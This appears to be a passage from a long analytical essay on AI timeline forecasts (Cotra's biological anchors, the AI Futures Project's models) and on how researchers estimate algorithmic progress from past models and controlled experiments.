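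The prediction about reasoning has failed. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year and requires full proofs. But the developers had also used reinforcement learning to teach these models to reason at length, so the result does not show what a larger text predictor would have done without that training.

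*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* raises a different doubt, arguing that transformers interpolate between training examples, whereas science needs laws that hold beyond the cases they were drawn from. For example, a neural network trained on part of the curve y = x² will fit that part but will not continue the parabola beyond it. GPT-3 answered only 35% of a set of conceptual physics questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

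According to the post, networks sometimes learn an exact rule, but this is probably rare. Its main evidence is an experiment on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A network with just enough parameters to represent the rules could not learn them from a million examples. But networks with many times more parameters did better, which is also an argument for scale.

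Readers pointed out that a model's training examples are far too sparse for it to interpolate between texts. It might instead interpolate between representations it has learned, but nobody had shown that this would limit it much. The physics questions came from MMLU, and GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the questions on that exam correctly overall. Together with the Olympiad results, this is strong evidence against the claim that interpolation would stop transformers early.

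### Too little text

By 2023 sceptics were concentrating on data. In *Will scaling work*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the argument as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic extends the scaling curves and estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper as well as a person would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train. Hoffmann's team had recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. A run of 10³⁵ FLOP would then need about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters and 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The sceptic estimates that developers have 100,000 times too little text, which implies a supply of about 6 trillion tokens. Reusing text and adding images would help, but not by a factor of 100,000.

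The believer expects models to generate their own training data. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, developers can reward the successful attempt, which makes success more common, and then move on to harder problems. The sceptic replies that reinforcement learning has so far only brought out abilities that models already had. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

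Later results have supported the believer on this point. Within a year OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and leading models now solve most of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who acknowledged that larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks but argued that scaling was continuing because developers could now also add compute while a model works on its answer. Nobody has tested the sceptic's estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP, because developers stopped relying on text prediction alone.

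### What an extended curve leaves out

Later models are a poor test of forecasts about scale because they also differ in data, design and training method. Google, quoted in Willison's *PaLM 2*, reported that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM but used more training compute and performed better. Google gave much of the credit to careful data selection and a more efficient design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a transformer in which most layers attend to only a selection of earlier tokens. It also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and an optimiser that adjusts each attention unit separately. If such a model performs as a curve fitted to GPT-3 predicts, some of the improvement that the curve attributes to scale may have come from other changes. Published loss figures, or a model such as GPT-4.5 that mainly added pretraining,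 provide a cleaner test.

Extending a curve is most reliable over a short distance and within one family of models trained on similar data with similar methods. It cannot predict that a better family will arrive. Finnveden recognised this, saying he would not be surprised if methods 10 to 100 times more efficient appeared within five years. He also thought researchers might find a much better way to reach the same scores than enlarging GPT-3.

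Finnveden's allowance treats the saving as constant. If a new method instead matches transformers where the extrapolation starts but has an exponent 25% higher, the remaining orders of magnitude fall by a fifth. Finnveden's five to six become four to just under five, a saving of 10 to 16 times, which his allowance roughly covers. For Patel's sceptic, who has about ten orders of magnitude to go from GPT-4, the saving is a factor of 100. Whether someone finds such a method therefore matters more the further a forecaster extends the curve.

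## Forecasts that model algorithmic progress

Finnveden allowed for better methods by dividing his final cost by ten. Other forecasters assume that methods improve every year, and multiply that improvement by the growth in computing power to get the growth in effective compute. For example, if spending on the largest training run doubles each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as it did the year before, training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.3 each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.64 a year.

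If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of today's largest model, it is 21 years away at these rates. If methods improve threefold a year instead, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year and AGI is 13 years away. Spending cannot double forever, so real forecasts assume that growth slows, but their dates still depend heavily on how fast methods improve.

### Cotra's biological anchors

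The best-known forecast of this kind is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She started from the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

No such system existed to measure, so she took her estimates from biology and called them anchors. One was the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another was the computation in the brains of all the animals in humanity's evolutionary history. The most heavily weighted anchors combined biology with machine learning. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does per second, assumed that evolution was about ten times better at design than engineers are, and imagined a neural network of matching power with a few hundred trillion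 parameters. The training compute was then

compute per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

The horizon is the number of seconds per example, or roughly how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a project might take months. Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative system would need, so she tried values from seconds to years. A horizon of one day requires 86,400 times as much compute as one of a second.

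She then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, until the total saving reached between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Combined with growth in spending and cheaper hardware, this gave a median date of about 2050.

Cotra based the halving time mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved about every 16 months, so that a network from 2019 needed 44 times less. She chose a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers could optimise directly for a clear benchmark like AlexNet's, but not for a transformative system that did not exist yet. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The halving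 time covered only steady progress, which she distinguished from a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run feasible.

### A bet about GPT-3

At Cotra's rate, methods would become 10 to 32 times more efficient in a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thought that systems like GPT-3 would improve faster. In an online exchange about the report, he asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah whether Shah would bet, at ten to one, that nobody would match GPT-3 with a hundredth of its compute by 2030.

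Shah declined and said he would rather take the other side. He said Cotra's estimate was low because researchers were not yet optimising for a transformative task, whereas they probably were optimising for GPT-3's kind of task. He also had less than 90% confidence in that part of the report. But he said a hundredfold gain over ten years differed significantly from another of Kokotajlo's claims, that existing techniques could already make training several orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

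So both men expected GPT-style systems to beat Cotra's rate, but they differed on how much this would bring transformative AI forward. Kokotajlo gave a 25% chance that a language model that did well on all the usual benchmarks would have developed general intelligence, and Shah gave 10 or 20%. Kokotajlo added that such a model might at least signal that general intelligence was near, perhaps with a more sophisticated architecture. Shah answered that Cotra's model already included continued improvements in architecture. It does account for steady improvements, but a change like the one from LSTMs to transformers fits less easily into a fixed halving time.

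### Why the date came out too late

Alexander (2026) concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that algorithmic progress was the input Cotra had gotten most wrong. Cotra had estimated it at about 30% a year, but the figure from later data was 200%, a tripling every year. At that rate, the hundredfold gain in Kokotajlo's bet takes a little over four years.

The data came from Epoch AI by way of John Crox, who in 2025 checked a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Training compute had grown 3.6 times a year and efficiency 3.0 times, so effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year, calculated from unrounded figures. Davidson's original model predicted about 2.5 times. (Alexander gives the predicted growth as 3.6, but that is the measured growth of training compute alone.) Dividing 2.5 by the assumed 30% annual gain in efficiency leaves growth of 1.9 times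 for training compute, so on a log scale the error about efficiency accounts for a little over half of the shortfall. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they ignored that companies were lengthening their training runs.

With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, rather than in the early 2040s as it originally did. In Crox's calculation, the newly measured growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his judgement that late-2024 models could already automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

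Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model would also have meant rethinking her caps on that progress. If methods improve threefold a year, they reach a cap of one order of magnitude in about two years and a cap of five orders of magnitude in ten and a half years.

Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and measured progress is much slower on easy tasks than on hard ones. Efficiency gains that grow with scale would produce the same pattern, because a study of how much compute a new network needs to match a small, old one measures the gain where it is smallest.

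Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had raised a deeper objection to Cotra's method. He expected a new paradigm that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent, and he thought it would arrive before the 2050s because so many people would be looking for it. Alexander finds that no such paradigm had arrived by 2026. The closest candidate is test-time compute, the extra computation that models have used since 2024 to reason before they answer, but he thinks it was too small a change to have caused much of the error.

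*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts test-time compute as exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A reader replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace further growth in training. Both could be right, but a forecast based only on training compute omits progress from test-time compute.

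The same essay argues that averaging the anchors was never sound. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. It fails if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, which the essay's author takes as a sign that the anchor was meaningless. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. The essay's author replies that absurd estimates cast doubt on the process that produced the others, even if they happen to cancel. Still, if removing the extreme anchors barely changes the date, they distorted the forecast less than the rate of progress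 it assumed.

### How the AI Futures model represents research

Cotra's rate of progress depended only on the date. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy made progress depend on research, using a semi-endogenous growth model from economics. In its simplest form, this is

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed since a base year. Its growth rate is g, R is research effort, and k, λ and β are constants. New ideas become harder to find as S rises, so progress slows if effort stays constant. If effort is already growing steadily, a one-off doubling speeds up progress temporarily. S then returns to its old growth rate, at 2^(λ/β) times the level it would otherwise have reached.

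The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, builds on this approach in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In its model, research effort combines coding, compute for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. People supply the coding and taste at first. Their research raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). As effective compute grows, AI becomes a better researcher and supplies more of the coding and taste, which raises software efficiency further. In most of the group's simulations, software accounts for more of the progress towards AGI than training compute does.

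The group used a measured trend instead of biological anchors. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given success rate. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the level they thought would be needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff.

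Diminishing returns made a large difference to the predicted dates. The group's previous model, from its scenario *AI 2027*, had implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Removing that assumption and lowering the estimate of how much early AI researchers would help delayed the predicted arrival of superhuman coding by about two years. Counting the compute needed for experiments added another year. Together with other changes, these revisions moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031.

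That date was very uncertain. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the parameter controlling whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier can, by itself, move the forecast for the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data to set this parameter.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method starts from a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and assumes that the Automated Coder arrives at a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates in the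 full model.

### The dates it gives now

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about 2030 in December 2025. It had moved to mid-2028 by the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Eli Lifland's median moved from mid-2032 to January 2030 over the same period.

In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than AGI. Both forecasts assume that developers do not deliberately slow down much.

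The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not firmly explain why the model had been so far off.

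Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, so outsiders cannot check it (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, has said that some evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

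*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) objects that the benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research task that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts imply. This is a serious objection to the forecast dates, because the group's time-horizon method assumes that benchmark performance carries over to research.

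Kokotajlo's own view combines the two routes to AGI. He wrote in December 2025 that the most plausible limits of current systems are their inability to keep learning after training and their need for so much data. He thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate almost all AI research despite these limits, and that the automated research would soon lead to discoveries that removed them.

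### The wider record

Cotra and most later forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

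Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

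*AI 2027* did comparatively well, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They were wrong mainly about benchmarks and revenue, so the record does not refute the objection that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work.

Todd says his early forecasts underestimated progress partly because he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He had correctly predicted continued progress from pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and software that lets models act as agents. None of these required replacing the transformer, but three of the four go beyond enlarging a text predictor, so the record does not support a forecast that simply extended GPT-3's curve.

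### What changes if gains depend on compute

All these models treat better methods as a multiplier on compute, which shifts the scaling curve sideways without changing its exponent. The multiplier, S, depends on the date in Cotra's model and on past research in Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's models, but in each it is the same for small and large training runs. In the AI Futures model, more compute also contributes to research by allowing more experiments, but this doesn't make a method's advantage grow with the size of the training run.

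Like Forethought, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few methods whose advantage grows in this way may account for much of the measured gain. In the extreme case, all of the measured threefold yearly gain would have come from growth in compute. Compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and 3.6^0.86 is 3.0, so S would be proportional to C^0.86. If growth in compute then slowed to twofold a year, S would grow only 1.8-fold (2^0.86). Effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas a forecaster who kept the old rate of algorithmic progress would expect sixfold. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it takes a four-order-of-magnitude increase in effective compute. That would take about seven years at the slower rate, instead of five at the rate the forecaster expected.

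Forecasts of automated research would also overestimate the speed of progress. Forecasters set the constants in the growth equation by comparing past research effort with past gains in efficiency. If growth in compute produced some of those gains, the equation overstates the effect of research. Many automated researchers working with a fixed supply of computers would then achieve less than the equation predicts, which is why Epoch AI describes scale-dependent methods as a compute bottleneck.

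A new method with a better exponent would cause the opposite error. If its exponent were 25% higher than the transformer's, efficiency would grow 4.1 times a year instead of 3.0 for as long as compute kept growing 3.6 times a year. None of these models predicts when such a method will arrive. Kokotajlo has asked whether forecasters should assign a yearly probability to a new paradigm changing the slope of the time-horizon trend.

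## Statistics on past models

The rates of algorithmic progress in these forecasts, such as Cotra's 30% a year and the later figure of threefold a year, come from studies of past models. Researchers estimate the rate either by tracking how much compute the most efficient model needs to reach a chosen score, or by fitting a formula to the compute, scores and release dates of many models.

### Tracking the compute for a fixed score

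Cotra started from an estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown set as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They retrained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet 21 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. EfficientNet used half as many operations per pass through the training images and needed 22 times fewer passes.

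Small choices affect such a figure. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30 times instead of 44. The choice of task matters more. In translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months, compared with every 16 months in image classification.

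The measured rate of progress can also depend on the score chosen. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate for a harder image-recognition score, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that the rate can vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a difficult one, because an early model might need almost unlimited compute to match a recent one. Savings that grow with scale would produce this pattern, but the evidence from language models fits it only loosely. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 15 months. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every six months, and the compute needed to match DeepMind's Gopher, a much harder target, halved every seven.

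Because few models are near any one score, the method can also give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was probably too low, because measuring efficiency at a fixed score leaves out the progress needed to first reach that score. For example, they guessed that enlarging a game-playing network from 2013 until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody would pay for that experiment, so they suggested estimating such compute savings from scaling laws.

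### Fitting a formula to many models

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, did this for image recognition. It found that the compute needed halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to over 25. In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI applied the method to language. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula was

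L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−pt) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−qt)

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The time in years is t, and p and q measure how fast each part of the loss falls when N and D are fixed.

In the fit, q was 0.036, meaning that better methods lowered the data part of the loss by about 3.5% a year. The data exponent β was only 0.040, so getting the same reduction from more text would take e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5 times as much. The parameter part adds another 6% a year, for a total gain of about 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's median estimate, from many refits on resampled data, is slightly faster, with the compute needed halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falling 2.7-fold a year.

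Epoch AI extrapolated this pace from 2014 to 2023 and got a total reduction of about 22,000-fold in the compute needed for a given performance, while the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. It called the extrapolation naive because no comparison in its data showed even a 10,000-fold reduction. In a separate calculation, it attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to algorithms. That favours the scaling camp, but the split assumes the two causes can be separated. If a method's advantage grows with compute, some of the improvement requires both the method and the scale.

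### The test for a changing exponent

The formula assumes that better methods shift the scaling curve without tilting it. To check this, Epoch AI fitted many alternative formulas, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. One alternative gave transformers their own exponents. Another let all models' exponents change over time but allowed no other progress, and a third added the usual yearly efficiency gain to the changing exponents.

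The formula in which only the exponents changed over time predicted about as badly as formulas with no algorithmic progress. Its average squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.049 for the main formula. A formula with both kinds of progress also had an error of 0.049, but nearly all of its progress came from the yearly saving. A formula with separate exponents for transformers had an error of 0.050. Epoch AI concluded that changes in exponents had been negligible.

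This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two drifting formulas barely let the exponents change. As written in the paper, they change each exponent in proportion to the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The fitted rates were 0.001 to 0.01, so the exponents could change by less than 0.0001 over those eleven years. Raising the data exponent from 0.040 to 0.050 would have required a rate of nearly 2. Giving transformers their own exponents is a fairer test, but the resulting difference in error is too small to support a firm conclusion.

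The data would make any such test difficult. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann's team have similar slopes, although their exponents for compute are 0.050 and 0.154. Since the data barely separate those two laws, they are unlikely to reveal a difference in exponents like the one Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs (0.067) and transformers (0.093). The scores are also noisy, because researchers prepared the test text in different ways and gave models different amounts of context. Epoch AI estimates that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

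A larger data set would not necessarily help, because newer models also tend to be bigger. An advantage that grows with compute therefore looks much like a constant yearly reduction in the compute needed, and a formula with a fixed exponent can fit the data equally well. Only models that are unusually large or small for their year can distinguish the two explanations. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers said that such models would help substantially, but that training small ones for this purpose would not be a clean solution. Techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and few people try to make them work well with little compute.

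Epoch AI estimated that the transformer itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. This estimate has a similar limitation, because its formula assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. The estimated reduction therefore hardly changes with compute, from a factor of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

### An old switch that keeps paying

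In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of this problem. Suppose that developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged their models, and that the transformer's advantage had grown tenfold by 2025. Epoch AI's method would count that growth as extra progress of 39% a year.

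Byrnes, relying on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, thinks this happened with two changes, the switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data. He guesses that all other improvements, including those to architectures and optimisers, have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

His account would explain why measured progress did not slow down after the transformer appeared. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured progress can stay fast for as long as training runs keep growing. Epoch AI had instead treated the lack of a slowdown as a reason to doubt that the transformer was the pivotal innovation and that later ones mattered less.

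A reader objected that the data after 2018 include models of different sizes from different years, so the method should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. The reader added that the close link between date and compute makes the results very noisy. Byrnes replied that Epoch AI's procedure gives a number that people easily misunderstand, but that he was not accusing Epoch AI of a mistake. He agreed that later models are much better at equal compute, partly because of better data.

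Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments had not tested, and credited one of them, the Muon optimiser, with a twofold saving. Byrnes had originally estimated the combined saving from all the smaller improvements at three to five times, and he raised this to ten after comments like these. His figure is an informal guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. His criticism of the eight-month figure requires only that some advantages have grown with scale, so it does not depend on this guess.

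### Laboratories that differ

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at a given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that methods differ between laboratories and partly determine how much compute and data each chooses to use. Whitfill sees reasons why this could bias the estimate in either direction. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a laboratory lead with less data, the fit overstates algorithmic progress.

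According to a comment on Byrnes's essay, Gopher, a model from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggests the reason may be Gopher's training data, which included far more books.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated data in which methods improved by 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its data set was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

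Whitfill also compared Epoch AI's data exponent of 0.04 with the 0.37 other researchers found in experiments with a single method. The yearly saving comes from dividing by this exponent, so as a first guess, Epoch AI may have overstated the rate about ninefold. If so, the 2.5-fold yearly saving in data calculated above would shrink to about 10%.

That guess is probably too pessimistic. As Whitfill acknowledges, the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. For example, the experiments subtracted an irreducible loss, whereas Epoch AI's main formula set it to zero. Subtracting it raises both the exponent and the yearly percentage by which the remaining loss falls. These changes largely cancel, so the ratio need not shrink much. The bias is still a serious problem, and more models of the same kind would not remove it. Ho, whose paper Whitfill was criticising, called the objection potentially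 devastating in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### Amodei's fourfold and the price of GPT-2

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that laboratories regularly find "compute multipliers", mostly small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He said his team's 2020 paper had implied progress of about 1.68 times a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving every 16 months. He guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

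Byrnes thinks this implies at least a 3,000-fold saving over seven years of work on transformers, which he does not believe. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though an outsider would see only more chips running as efficiently as before. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts it twice. Figures collected by a reader support part of this argument. In large training runs from 2019 to 2025, chips ran at 30% to 55% of their maximum speed, with no steady rise.

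Other readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which he thought had risen, and that his multipliers might include better data. Byrnes changed his wording but kept the figure of 3,000, which looks too high as a reading of Amodei. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then rose smoothly to 4 by 2025, the total over seven years is about 330. Amodei also said that the 2020 figure left out hardware, so his 4 may include better chips, which would make it a poor measure of algorithms alone.

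Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it might consist of

- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms
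- a factor of 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently
- a factor of 8 from better data.

He chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to show that his account could fit. In this split, only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40. If the number had halved every 8.4 months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,000. The comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. It is also at a small scale, where an advantage that grows with compute would be small. The savings in today's training runs could therefore be much larger than a factor of 40.

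### A best guess of tenfold a year

More recent estimates have not converged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and measured the slope of capability against compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Compute explained only part of the improvement in leading models, and better software accounted for the rest. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the estimate was fourfold with the slope from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1, where capability rose more slowly with compute. The researchers say software progress might also change the slope, but they had too little data to test this.

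*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a factor of 2.5 a year, giving the most weight to an estimate for the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. The table converts the main estimates to yearly savings.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Not given |
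| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Across the pretraining studies that Ho reviewed for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, the error bars range from 1.1× to 300× per year. His own best guess, which he says might change from one day to the next, is 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

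Ho believes the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, mainly because different estimation methods and Amodei's remarks all suggest it. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about as much training compute but scores far higher on MMLU. This implies a two- to fivefold saving each year. His guess is higher than most published estimates partly because it includes post-training, which they capture poorly. By one estimate, teaching models to reason brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho lowered his guess only slightly to account for the possibility that developers train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work.

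The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use similar records of past models and have the same problems. The tenfold gain from reasoning happened once, and nobody knows whether post-training will produce another each year. A severalfold gain each year is plausible for the recent past, but the evidence that it was tenfold rather than threefold is weak.

Ho doubts that the measured saving comes entirely from methods whose advantage grows with compute, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause of that improvement.

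## Controlled experiments on past improvements

Historically, newer methods and larger budgets arrived together, but experimenters can separate their effects by using old and new methods to train models of several sizes on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM, a 2017-style transformer and a modern transformer. Their results are the main evidence that changing the architecture steepened the scaling curve for language.

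### Old and new networks on the same text

The researchers first took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute saved |
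|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the function each unit applies to its input) | 1.17 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding (how the network represents word order) | 1.44 times |
| Normalising before each layer's operations instead of after | 1.87 times |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 times |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 times |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |

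If the first five savings multiplied together, a modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than a 2017-style one. But when the researchers reverted all of these components together, the difference was only 1.33 times by their fitted curves, or 2.7 times by individual training runs. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Reverting one component at a time therefore makes each new component look more valuable than it was. They also found that papers proposing a component report larger savings than later papers that test it. A forecaster who multiplies published savings will overestimate progress for both reasons.

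To see how savings change with scale, the researchers trained three families of networks on C4, a public collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. They trained each network on 40 tokens per parameter and worked out how the best learning rate changes with size separately for each family.

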